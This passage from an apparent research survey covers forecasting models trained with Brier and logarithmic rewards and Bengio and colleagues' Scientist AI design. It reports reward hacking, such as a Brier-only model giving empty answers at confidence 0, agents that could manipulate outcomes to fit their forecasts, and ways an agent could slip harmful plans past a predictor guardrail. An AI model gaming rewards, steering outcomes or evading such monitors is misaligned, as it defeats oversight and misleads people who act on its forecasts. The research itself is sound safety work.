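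## Language models rewarded with the Brier score

The experiments described so far used small predictors, and most of the predictors in the arguments were hypothetical. Since 2025, several research groups have trained ordinary language models with a proper scoring rule as the reward. Pretraining already minimises a logarithmic score on the next token, but this later training is closer to rewarding an oracle. The model reasons in writing and states a probability, and a program calculates the reward from that probability and the correct answer.

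Some groups reward language models with the Brier score to teach them forecasting, and others to teach them how likely their own answers are to be right. The second use adds a difficulty because the model chooses the answer, and its score depends on whether that answer is right.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward for a forecast *p* was the negative Brier loss, −(p − y)², and a reply without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible score. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because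 it would have started to memorise the outcomes on a second pass.

A larger run added about 100,000 computer-generated questions. The researchers tested the result on 1,265 later questions, averaging seven forecasts for each. The Brier loss was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model. They also grouped forecasts by stated probability and measured *calibration error*, the average gap between that probability and how often the events happened. It fell from 0.089 to 0.062, while o1's was 0.093.

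Newer systems also learn to search for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) rewards a searching agent with 1 − (p − y)² on resolved Polymarket questions. It hides the market prices during training so the agent can't earn its reward by copying them. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-4.5-Air search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 training events.

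The Brier score used here adds up the squared errors over all outcomes. On events from March to May 2026, training lowered the loss from 0.731 to 0.626. The outcome the model rated most likely happened 50.5% of the time after training, up from 41.6% before. Giving every outcome the same probability would have produced a loss of 0.771.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles that the system had found before and after training. The later articles lowered every model's loss by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both had the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. So most of the improvement seems to have come from estimating probabilities better from the evidence, rather than from finding better evidence.

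### When the training algorithm changes the rule

A strictly proper reward can still teach a model to misreport. Many of these projects use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This division can distort the incentive to report honestly because the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred.

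Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, the update aims at a distorted set of probabilities. It divides the true probability of each outcome by the spread of scores the group would get if that outcome happened, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model's reports cluster closely around 0.7. Under the Brier score, the spread is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it doesn't. Leaving out a small constant in the formula, the update aims at

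(0.7 / 0.3) / (0.7 / 0.3 + 0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.845

As the reports rise, the target rises ahead of them, and in this simple case nothing stops the drift before certainty.

When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were, although that model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. In a controlled comparison, Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score but left accuracy about the same. Subtracting the group's average reward is safe because it preserves the direction of the expected update. The models in both studies were myopic and had no influence on events, so the distortion came entirely from the algorithm.

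### Choosing the answer to be scored on

Many questions have no fixed list of outcomes. A model asked who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine gives one name and the probability that the name is right. The scored event is then "this answer is correct", so the model's answer determines which event is scored.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If it gives that name and honestly reports 0.3, its expected Brier loss is 0.21. If it gives an invented name and honestly reports 0, its loss is zero. A model rewarded only with the Brier score therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and truthfully reporting that it is wrong. A predictor that steers its user towards an easy option has the same incentive, but here the model makes the choice itself.

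Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add 1 for a correct answer. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (p − c)²

If a model honestly reports its confidence in an answer that has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table compares the expected rewards for honest confidence, using natural logarithms.

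| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 if correct | Logarithmic score plus 1 if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to earn a higher expected reward than a deliberate mistake. A larger bonus for correct answers narrows the range in which deliberate mistakes do better but never eliminates it, because the expected logarithmic score falls infinitely steeply as the chance of being right rises from zero. If the designer clips the score to keep confidence between 1% and 99%, a bonus of about 4.6 is enough to eliminate the range.

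The condition behind this is older than the language models. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper, considers asking an oracle for the most likely value of some quantity together with its probability *o*. Let F be 1 if the quantity takes the value that the oracle named, and 0 otherwise. The score is

g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

where *g* is a convex curve. An honest oracle expects g(o), so the paper requires *g* to be *increasing* as well as convex. The oracle then gains by naming the likeliest value. The usual curve for the Brier score, −o(1 − o), fails this test because it falls until it reaches one half.

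The curve o² meets the condition, and putting it into the formula gives 2Fo − o², the reward that Damani and colleagues used eight years later. The 2017 paper also notes that the plain Brier score equals this reward minus F², and that the oracle has no influence over F². That is right when the user specifies the event, but an oracle that names the value does influence F². The extra 1 for a correct answer cancels the subtracted F². Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, in which a predictor buys shares in the success of the chosen option, gives half this reward.

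The difficulty doesn't arise if the designer fixes the possible outcomes and the model assigns a probability to each. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict which of eight speed ranges a piece of graphics-chip code will fall into. The reward includes an accuracy bonus and a Brier term that covers all eight ranges, so the model can't make the Brier term easier to score well on by naming an unlikely range.

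### What the models learned

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the training examples, so the answer was often uncertain. The table shows results on test questions with both paragraphs present.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration error |
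|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model in the last row started from the one trained for correctness, which got 63% of answers right. Rewarded only with the Brier score, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. It would look like the best model in the table if judged only by the last two columns.

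The result for the logarithmic version is harder to explain. Deliberate mistakes should have earned more reward whenever the model was unsure, yet it kept answering, which shows that training doesn't always produce the behaviour a reward favours. In a simpler test, where a model guessed which of five options a random process would pick next, the logarithmic reward did cause a collapse, and the model chose an invalid option with confidence 0 almost every time. The model trained on correctness plus the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. Damani and colleagues think the difference depends on the data and the size of the model.

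A model trained this way can also decline to answer too often. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. They first tried the reward whose expected value is p². This reward ranks answers correctly, but the model still replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

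The expected reward, p², is nearly flat close to zero. Replacing an answer that has a 2% chance of being right with one that has a 5% chance raises it by only 0.0021. Chandak and colleagues added 1 to the reward for a correct answer, which makes the expected reward p² + p. The same improvement then raises it by 0.0321, about fifteen times as much. With this change, the model answered "Unknown" in about 4% of cases, and its accuracy improved. On events from May to August 2025, the final system had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with fifteen times as many parameters.

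A designer can also prevent the reward from influencing which answer the model gives. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), a model with 8 billion parameters first answers a trivia question. The researchers then hold the answer fixed and train only the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is a clipped logarithmic score, log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence converted to a probability. Calibration error on the TriviaQA dataset fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activations had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

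These gains only partly carry over to other kinds of questions. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on correctness plus the Brier score had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.40 for the starting model. The trivia model's error was 0.11 on medical exam questions, but on common-sense questions it was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model.

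### The two conditions inside an archive

Except for the Brier-only model, these systems come close to meeting both conditions during training, because the outcomes are already settled and each answer earns its own reward. The Brier-only model's questions were also settled in advance, but its choice of answer determined whether "this answer is correct" was true. Training on settled questions doesn't show what a model will do once people read its forecasts.

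Rewarding each answer separately may keep a model from learning to write useful notes for later answers. One version of the *AlphaBet* system keeps a notebook across forecasting dates. Each forecast is rewarded only with that date's score, so the model gets no credit for a note that improves a later forecast. The version with the notebook did slightly worse than the one without it (0.630 against 0.626), though the difference is well within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues suggest the missing credit as a plausible reason and leave a reward that counts later dates to future work.

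In an archive, such a reward would mainly encourage better notes. It would also end episodic myopia, which matters once people read the forecasts. Suppose the website publishes the first of four forecasts for the crowdfunding campaign, whose honest forecast is 0.7, and keeps the rest private. If the first forecast earns only its own score, publishing 0.9 gains 0.024 over publishing 0.7. But publishing 0.9 also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the loss on each later date by 0.038. If the first forecast gets credit for all four dates and the later forecasts are accurate, publishing 0.9 gains 0.139 in total.

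### How good AI forecasters are

People have more reason to act on forecasts that beat what they already know. In Turtel and colleagues' test, Polymarket's prices did much better than the trained model, with a Brier loss of 0.151 against 0.190. Ye and colleagues' 2026 results also put the crowd ahead. On the logarithmic score, the trained system trailed the crowd by an average of 0.399, and the best model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, trailed it by 0.364. If the logarithms are natural, Sonnet typically gave the true outcome about 70% of the probability that the crowd gave it. The comparison leaves out the largest commercial models, so the best AI forecasters may be closer to the crowd than Sonnet was.

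A forecaster can be worse than the market overall and still know something that the market doesn't. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying or selling one share on each of their test questions, and their model made $52 on a total stake of $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The simulation added one cent per trade for costs and assumed that the bets had no effect on the price. Large-scale trading would move prices, which are forecasts that other people read. The news-trained system of Chandak and colleagues has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

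### Training on questions that are still open

If people act on a model's forecasts, the outcomes will enter the archives used to train later models. Training on these archives resembles the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, which tends towards fixed points if the model's influence on the data is moderate. Training directly on open questions links a forecast more closely to its reward.

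*FutureWorld* (2026) trains an agent to forecast events that haven't happened yet, using the same negative Brier reward once the outcomes are known. The paper reports that forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. Every training episode is in effect an erasure if nobody reads the forecasts before the events. If people do read them, the details of the algorithm matter, because policy-gradient methods can reward a forecast for changing the outcome.

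Turtel and colleagues trained their best model with ReMax, which they describe as comparing each reward with a separately learned baseline. If such a method were used on live questions, it would reinforce the exaggerated crowdfunding forecast, because that forecast scores better than the baseline.

GRPO compares the forecast with other attempts at the same question, all scored against the same real outcome. Once the published forecast of 0.9 has raised the chance of success to 78%, its expected loss is about 0.186, while an unpublished attempt that reported 0.7 has a lower expected loss of 0.178. Subtracting the group's average score is the same, apart from a constant factor, as subtracting the average score of the other attempts, which is Hudson's zero-sum rule. So GRPO without the division by the standard deviation may remove much of the incentive to influence outcomes, although its users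 dropped the division for other reasons.

This protection depends on the attempts having roughly the same information. An agent that can do more than search could, in one attempt, post a message that makes an event likely and then forecast the event with confidence. In the other attempts, the agent doesn't know about the message, so its forecasts are too low and the manipulative attempt scores better. Hudson's predictors had the same problem when one had information that its rival lacked, but here the agent creates the advantage itself.

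## Scientist AI and the disinterested predictor

Nearly every reward discussed so far depends on what happens in the world, which is why a predictor could gain by influencing the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a predictor, called *Scientist AI*, without any such reward. It would have a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It is meant as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals.

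The 2025 paper accepts the familiar worries that an oracle might try to make the world more predictable or choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The design therefore uses a fixed training objective that involves no interaction with the world, and the system keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask for a probability on the assumption that nobody sees the answer, as Maxwell suggested.

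Assuming that nobody reads the answer can leave the prediction undefined. A conditional probability is the probability that the event and the condition both hold, divided by the probability of the condition. If the data rule out a world in which nobody reads the answer, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could then influence which answer the system gives, so they would have the system reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

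In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the design into a mathematical framework and handle influential forecasts differently. They call the predictor *disinterested* because its training is meant to give it no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about.

### A fixed target instead of an outcome

The predictor deals with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it should report the *Bayesian posterior*:

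Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the *prior*, which assigns a probability to every candidate account of what causes what, before any evidence comes in. Shorter accounts would usually start with a higher probability. Dₙ is a dataset of *n* records. Updating on these records shifts probability toward the accounts that explain them well, and the posterior is the resulting probability of *y*. The paper calls an answer honest if it follows the posterior without regard to the effects of giving it. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the prior poor.

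A scoring rule compares a report with an event, whereas this design compares the predictor's answer with the posterior, which no published forecast can change once the designers have fixed the prior and the records. Training minimises an objective J, which must be zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. For example, J could be the average of (Q − Pₙ)² over all questions, where Q is the predictor's answer and Pₙ is the posterior. This average resembles the expected Brier loss without the q(1 − q) term, where q is the event's probability. A forecaster could shrink that term by making events more predictable.

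However, nobody can calculate the posterior for a realistic prior and dataset, and the paper states what J must achieve without giving a formula for it. The paper describes training as removing inconsistencies. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.5 to B if A is true, and 0.4 to A and B both being true. These answers conflict, because 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3, and a training program can detect the conflict without observing A or B. Consistency alone doesn't determine the posterior, so the objective must also make the answers depend on the prior and the records.

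### Recording claims as claims

A system that learns from human writing might learn what people say instead of what is true. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes Scientist AI as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?". The 2026 paper's method, *epistemic contextualisation*, sorts every record into one of two kinds before training. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when.

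Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement on a certain date and leaves open whether the product is safe. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 50% probability to the product being safe, and the company would call the product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. The statement raises the probability of safety only to about 52%. If an independent laboratory would report safety 95% of the time for a safe product and 10% of the time for an unsafe one, its report of safety alone would raise the probability from 50% to about 90%.

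Outside mathematics and science, few records would count as direct facts, so the predictor might never learn to use the factual form of a statement. The paper raises this objection itself and answers it by requiring the predictor to consider, for each claim in the data, "this claim is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. This gives the predictor practice with the factual form on every claim. It still has to attach the intended meaning to "this is true", and the paper assumes that it will, because one fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate story about each person.

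The paper doesn't supply an algorithm for sorting the records. The sorting matters because the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. If the sorter marked the company's statement as a fact, the predictor would put the chance that the product is safe at 100%. The paper proposes treating records as communication acts by default and flagging suspicious ones.

A network might also contain information that it can't or doesn't express in statements. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that the system might leave out such information but argued that people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution.

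### Consequence-invariant training

According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers train current models to please users, and this teaches the models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs. LawZero, the nonprofit behind Scientist AI, wants training to leave those consequences out. The 2026 paper calls this *consequence-invariant training*. It could proceed as follows:

1. The designers choose a prior and freeze the dataset.
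2. A program draws training questions, including questions about harm and about what would follow if the system published a particular forecast. How often a question comes up can't depend on which outcome anyone prefers.
3. The predictor answers, and J penalises disagreement with the posterior.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce J. If a calculation includes the effects of a published forecast, a stop-gradient or a similar device keeps those effects from influencing the update.
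5. The designers choose among saved versions of the network using only measures calculated from the frozen data.
6. After release, the designers may record what happens, but only for the dataset of a later training run.

Each update therefore depends on the frozen data, the prior and the random choices of the training program. The predictor can learn that a forecast of 90% would cause a bank run, and training penalizes it for getting this wrong but neither rewards nor penalizes it for the run itself.

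The rule forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This excludes reinforcement learning on live forecasts, even when the reward is a strictly proper score. It also excludes releasing several versions and keeping the one with the smallest error. An outer loop of this kind led Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners to give up immediate rewards for later ones.

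Training on questions about published forecasts also reduces the underspecification that comes from training only on historical data, where many different policies earn the same score. J has only one minimum, which covers questions about influential forecasts. But J identifies the policy only at zero loss, which no real network will reach.

### A forecast of a bank run

When a newspaper will print a forecast of a bank run for people to read, the predictor treats the printed figure as an *intervention*, something set from outside. It estimates separately how likely a run would be for each figure the newspaper could print. A surrounding program called the *scaffold* then chooses what to print by looking for a fixed point, a figure that equals the probability of a run if that figure is printed.

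The scaffold also has a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm if the figure is published with the risk if it is withheld. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withholds the figure if publishing it would increase the risk by at least a threshold amount. Suppose the chance of a run would be 15% with no forecast.

| Printed chance of a run | Predictor's answer for that case | Fixed point? | Increase in log-odds over silence |
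|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0 |
| 30% | about 25% | No | 0.64 |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 2.14 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 3.93 |

If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm and set the threshold at 0.5, the scaffold can print only 10%. The people who write the scaffold choose among the fixed points, and the paper requires their criteria to be explicit and open to audit. The predictor doesn't influence this choice and isn't rewarded for it. Something still has to pick a fixed point, as Heitzig points out, but here outsiders can inspect the rule.

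The rule still has to cover this case. If the designers had considered only weapons and cyberattacks, all three fixed points would pass the guardrail. The paper also allows the scaffold to choose the figure with the smallest gap between the printed number and the predictor's answer, but that gap is zero at every fixed point.

The plain question, "How likely is a run?", also has a single answer, because the posterior averages over the figures that the newspaper might print. If the predictor gave 10% and 90% equal probability of being printed, it would answer 50%. That forecast would be too high if printed, because printing any figure between 10% and 60% makes the chance of a run lower than that figure. The scaffold therefore needs to query the predictor about specific printed figures. The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since one definition makes the released number a fixed point and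 a later one makes it the answer to the plain question.

When there is no fixed point, the paper suggests printing the figure that comes closest. This would produce a bad outcome in Hudson's intensive care unit, where only patients with a forecast risk above 70% get extra care. A forecast of 70% misses the true risk by 20 percentage points, and one just above 70% misses it by about 50, so the scaffold would print 70% and the patient would get no extra care. If printing no forecast also means no extra care, the guardrail detects no increase in risk and allows the figure. The designers could avoid this by ranking the candidates by expected harm first, or by asking for conditional forecasts.

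### What the paper proves

The main safety result concerns a harmful event that the designers specify. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event, over the whole period of use, by more than a chosen limit. This increase is measured under the posterior, so a danger that isn't evident from the data doesn't count.

The result uses two quantities, R and C. At each level of the loss J, some share of randomly initialised networks with about that loss are dangerous predictors. R is the largest such share at any loss level, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any loss level. The table lists the paper's formal results.

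| Result | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterest of the posterior | Swapping futures that the prior can't tell apart never changes the posterior's answers | The past determines the dataset, and the condition in the question has a positive probability |
| Epistemic caution | Cases in which the predictor is nearly certain and the posterior isn't become rare | The predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask |
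| Accuracy on deducible statements | Verdicts of true, false or unknown approach those of a posterior with unlimited data | J has its only minimum at the posterior, computing power and data keep growing, and the data are informative |
| Safety in the limit | A fully trained predictor behind the guardrail stays within the harm limit | The answers approach the posterior, and the posterior itself would stay within the limit behind the same guardrail |
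| Safety during training | The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | C is finite, and training never reaches predictors that random initialisation excludes |
| Geometric refinement | The dangerous share falls exponentially as the number of independent ways to err grows | A limited set of error patterns covers all dangerous predictors, each pattern is exponentially rare, initialisation adds little bias towards them, and training favours predictors only through features it can observe |

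The wider argument requires further assumptions. One of the causal accounts in the prior must be correct, and the causal laws behind past events must also govern future ones. The records must be true, and nobody can have selected them or designed the prior to steer the system. Training must give enough weight to questions about harm. The paper also assumes that the predictor will come to understand statements as people intend them and that facts will explain most claims better than the speakers' habits do. It supports the last two assumptions with informal arguments.

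Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, and they propose tests that others could run, such as checking whether a predictor answers paraphrases of a question consistently.

### How much disinterest the proof secures

The formal test of disinterest uses *consequence shuffling*, which relabels possible futures without changing the past or the prior probability of anything. A predictor passes if the relabelling never changes its answers. The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Every forecast within that range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor with a preference could steer the marker without losing accuracy.

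To bring the marker to +10, for example, a predictor could report a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was left of +10, and a 25% chance whenever it was right of +10. But left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a disinterested predictor's reported chances of a step to the right from +3 and from −3 must add up to 100%. The steering predictor's add up to 150%, so it fails the test. A predictor that steers the marker to 0 reports 25% at +3 and 75% at −3, so it passes. The paper acknowledges that the test cannot detect steering toward a symmetrical target.

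The bank is a harder case because a run and an ordinary day aren't interchangeable. Everything known about banks distinguishes them, so the shuffling test may not rule out a preference between them. Depositors are protected there because each question about a printed figure has one correct answer and the scaffold chooses the figure openly.

The proof also covers only the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect a network to fail the test at the start of training, so they ask instead for a symmetrical training process. This is a weaker property, because a symmetrical process could produce a predictor that steers to +10, provided it was equally likely to produce one that steers to −10. They also leave open exactly how the mathematical symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. They therefore argue, but don't prove, that a trained network will have no goals of its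 own.

The argument requires C × R to be small. If one in a billion random networks at a given loss were dangerous, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. If training multiplied it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is no guarantee. The authors say that the theorem is simple algebra given the limit on C, and that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

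Their case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a predictor with a single blind spot, such as not recognising gradual manipulation, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 1%.

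The geometric refinement has the same weakness. Suppose a predictor can err in 10,000 independent directions, and 100 of them matter for a certain harm. If errors are spread evenly over all directions, the harmful ones contain about 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they contain at least 10% is less than 10⁻³¹³. The paper warns that this advantage can collapse if the harmful directions barely affect the loss, because networks with similar losses can then differ greatly in those directions.

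The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal in favour of dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Opponents of the gradient-descent argument for myopia, who expect training to teach general planning skills, would consider this accident more likely. If predictors that plan well are more often dangerous, training could raise the share of dangerous predictors without rewarding harm. The paper says such correlations are possible but probably weak, and it doesn't measure them. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

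### Training again on a changed world

The rules for a single training run are strict, but later runs may use records of what happened after earlier forecasts. In the crowdfunding example, ordinary retraining approached the fixed point only gradually.

Scientist AI's records would include the published figure as a possible cause of the result. The next predictor could therefore learn that publishing 0.5 for many similar campaigns led 62% of them to succeed and, after another round, that publishing 0.62 led to 66.8%. If it has reason to think the relationship is a straight line, it can calculate the fixed point of 0.7 from those two results. Ordinary retraining doesn't learn how people react to forecasts, so in this case it would only approach 0.7 over repeated rounds.

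The predictor learns only about forecasts that people have seen, though. If the scaffold always prints 10% for banks like the one in the example, the new records contain no evidence of what a forecast of 60% or 90% would do. The predictor has to infer this from older or artificial cases, and the paper suggests adding small, deliberate examples of self-fulfilling forecasts to the data. The approach also depends on people reacting to forecasts as they did in the past, which they might not do once a whole market relies on the same predictor.

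There is only a narrow difference between using an outcome as evidence and using it to grade the predictor. Suppose one version publishes a 0.9 probability that a campaign will succeed, and it does. The designers are allowed to add the forecast and the result to the next dataset, where every new predictor has to explain them, but they are not allowed to keep that version because its forecast did well. In practice, a company that drops a design after a year of poor forecasts has selected its next predictor by deployment results, even if its training code contains no such rule. Lu and Bengio want developers to record outcomes during deployment to support "continuing improvement". This would be consistent with the 2026 paper if the improvements went into the scaffold or the dataset, but not if the outcomes determined which predictor was kept.

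An earlier predictor may also have shaped the data used to train a later one. The paper argues that training gives no predictor an incentive to manipulate future data, because its own training has already ended. A predictor that had acquired a goal by accident could still influence its successor's data, and the paper doesn't cover data that somebody has selected to steer the system. The guarantee also applies to only a single predictor, and the paper leaves open whether several interacting predictors would be safe.

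### Checking a system that acts

Bengio and his co-authors also want the predictor to check AI agents. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent with a goal proposes to install a software patch. The predictor only answers questions about this plan, estimating how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with thresholds that people have set. It can then allow the patch, ask a person to approve it or fall back on something safer.

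This arrangement is an agent, as the 2026 paper accepts. The 2025 paper notes that one could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding it the results. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any oracle that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions consist of text. On that view, the design limits a system's power to act but doesn't remove it. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since the other 2026 paper calls the predictor non-agentic if it doesn't select answers to achieve goals, whether or not its answers have effects.

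A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. If each of 100 actions adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a disaster, a threshold of 0.1 allows them all. If the increases simply add up, the chance of disaster would rise from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole period, but leave its design to later work.

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare also weakens when the predictor serves as a guardrail for an agent that seeks harm. In the oracle setting, a predictor that answers 50% to everything is useless but fairly harmless. As a guardrail, it assigns the same risk to acting and not acting, so under the paper's relative threshold it approves every action. This failure requires no coordinated pattern of errors. Training should remove such crude ignorance, because J penalises wrong answers about harm, but R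 takes the worst case over all loss levels, including those of untrained networks.

Better predictors have a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose a predictor overlooks the danger in one harmful plan out of a thousand, and its errors on different plans are independent. An agent that submits a thousand harmful plans then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The predictor has no goal and its errors are unintentional, but the agent can find them by submitting many plans. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover unintentional errors or deliberately misleading questions.

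Published criticism has focused on using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and that if the two were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. The 2025 Scientist AI paper had already conceded that a guardrail might not guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals, and suggested that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent. Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one safeguard alongside restricted permissions, independent verification and monitoring that the agent can't detect.

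A competitive system may also need to search databases, run programs and choose experiments. The 2026 paper proposes that the scaffold do this, as long as the results reach the predictor only as evidence for the current question. Developers might get better performance by training the predictor on the real-world results of its tool use, but the paper says that this would bring back the pressure to select for consequences and that its safety argument would no longer apply.
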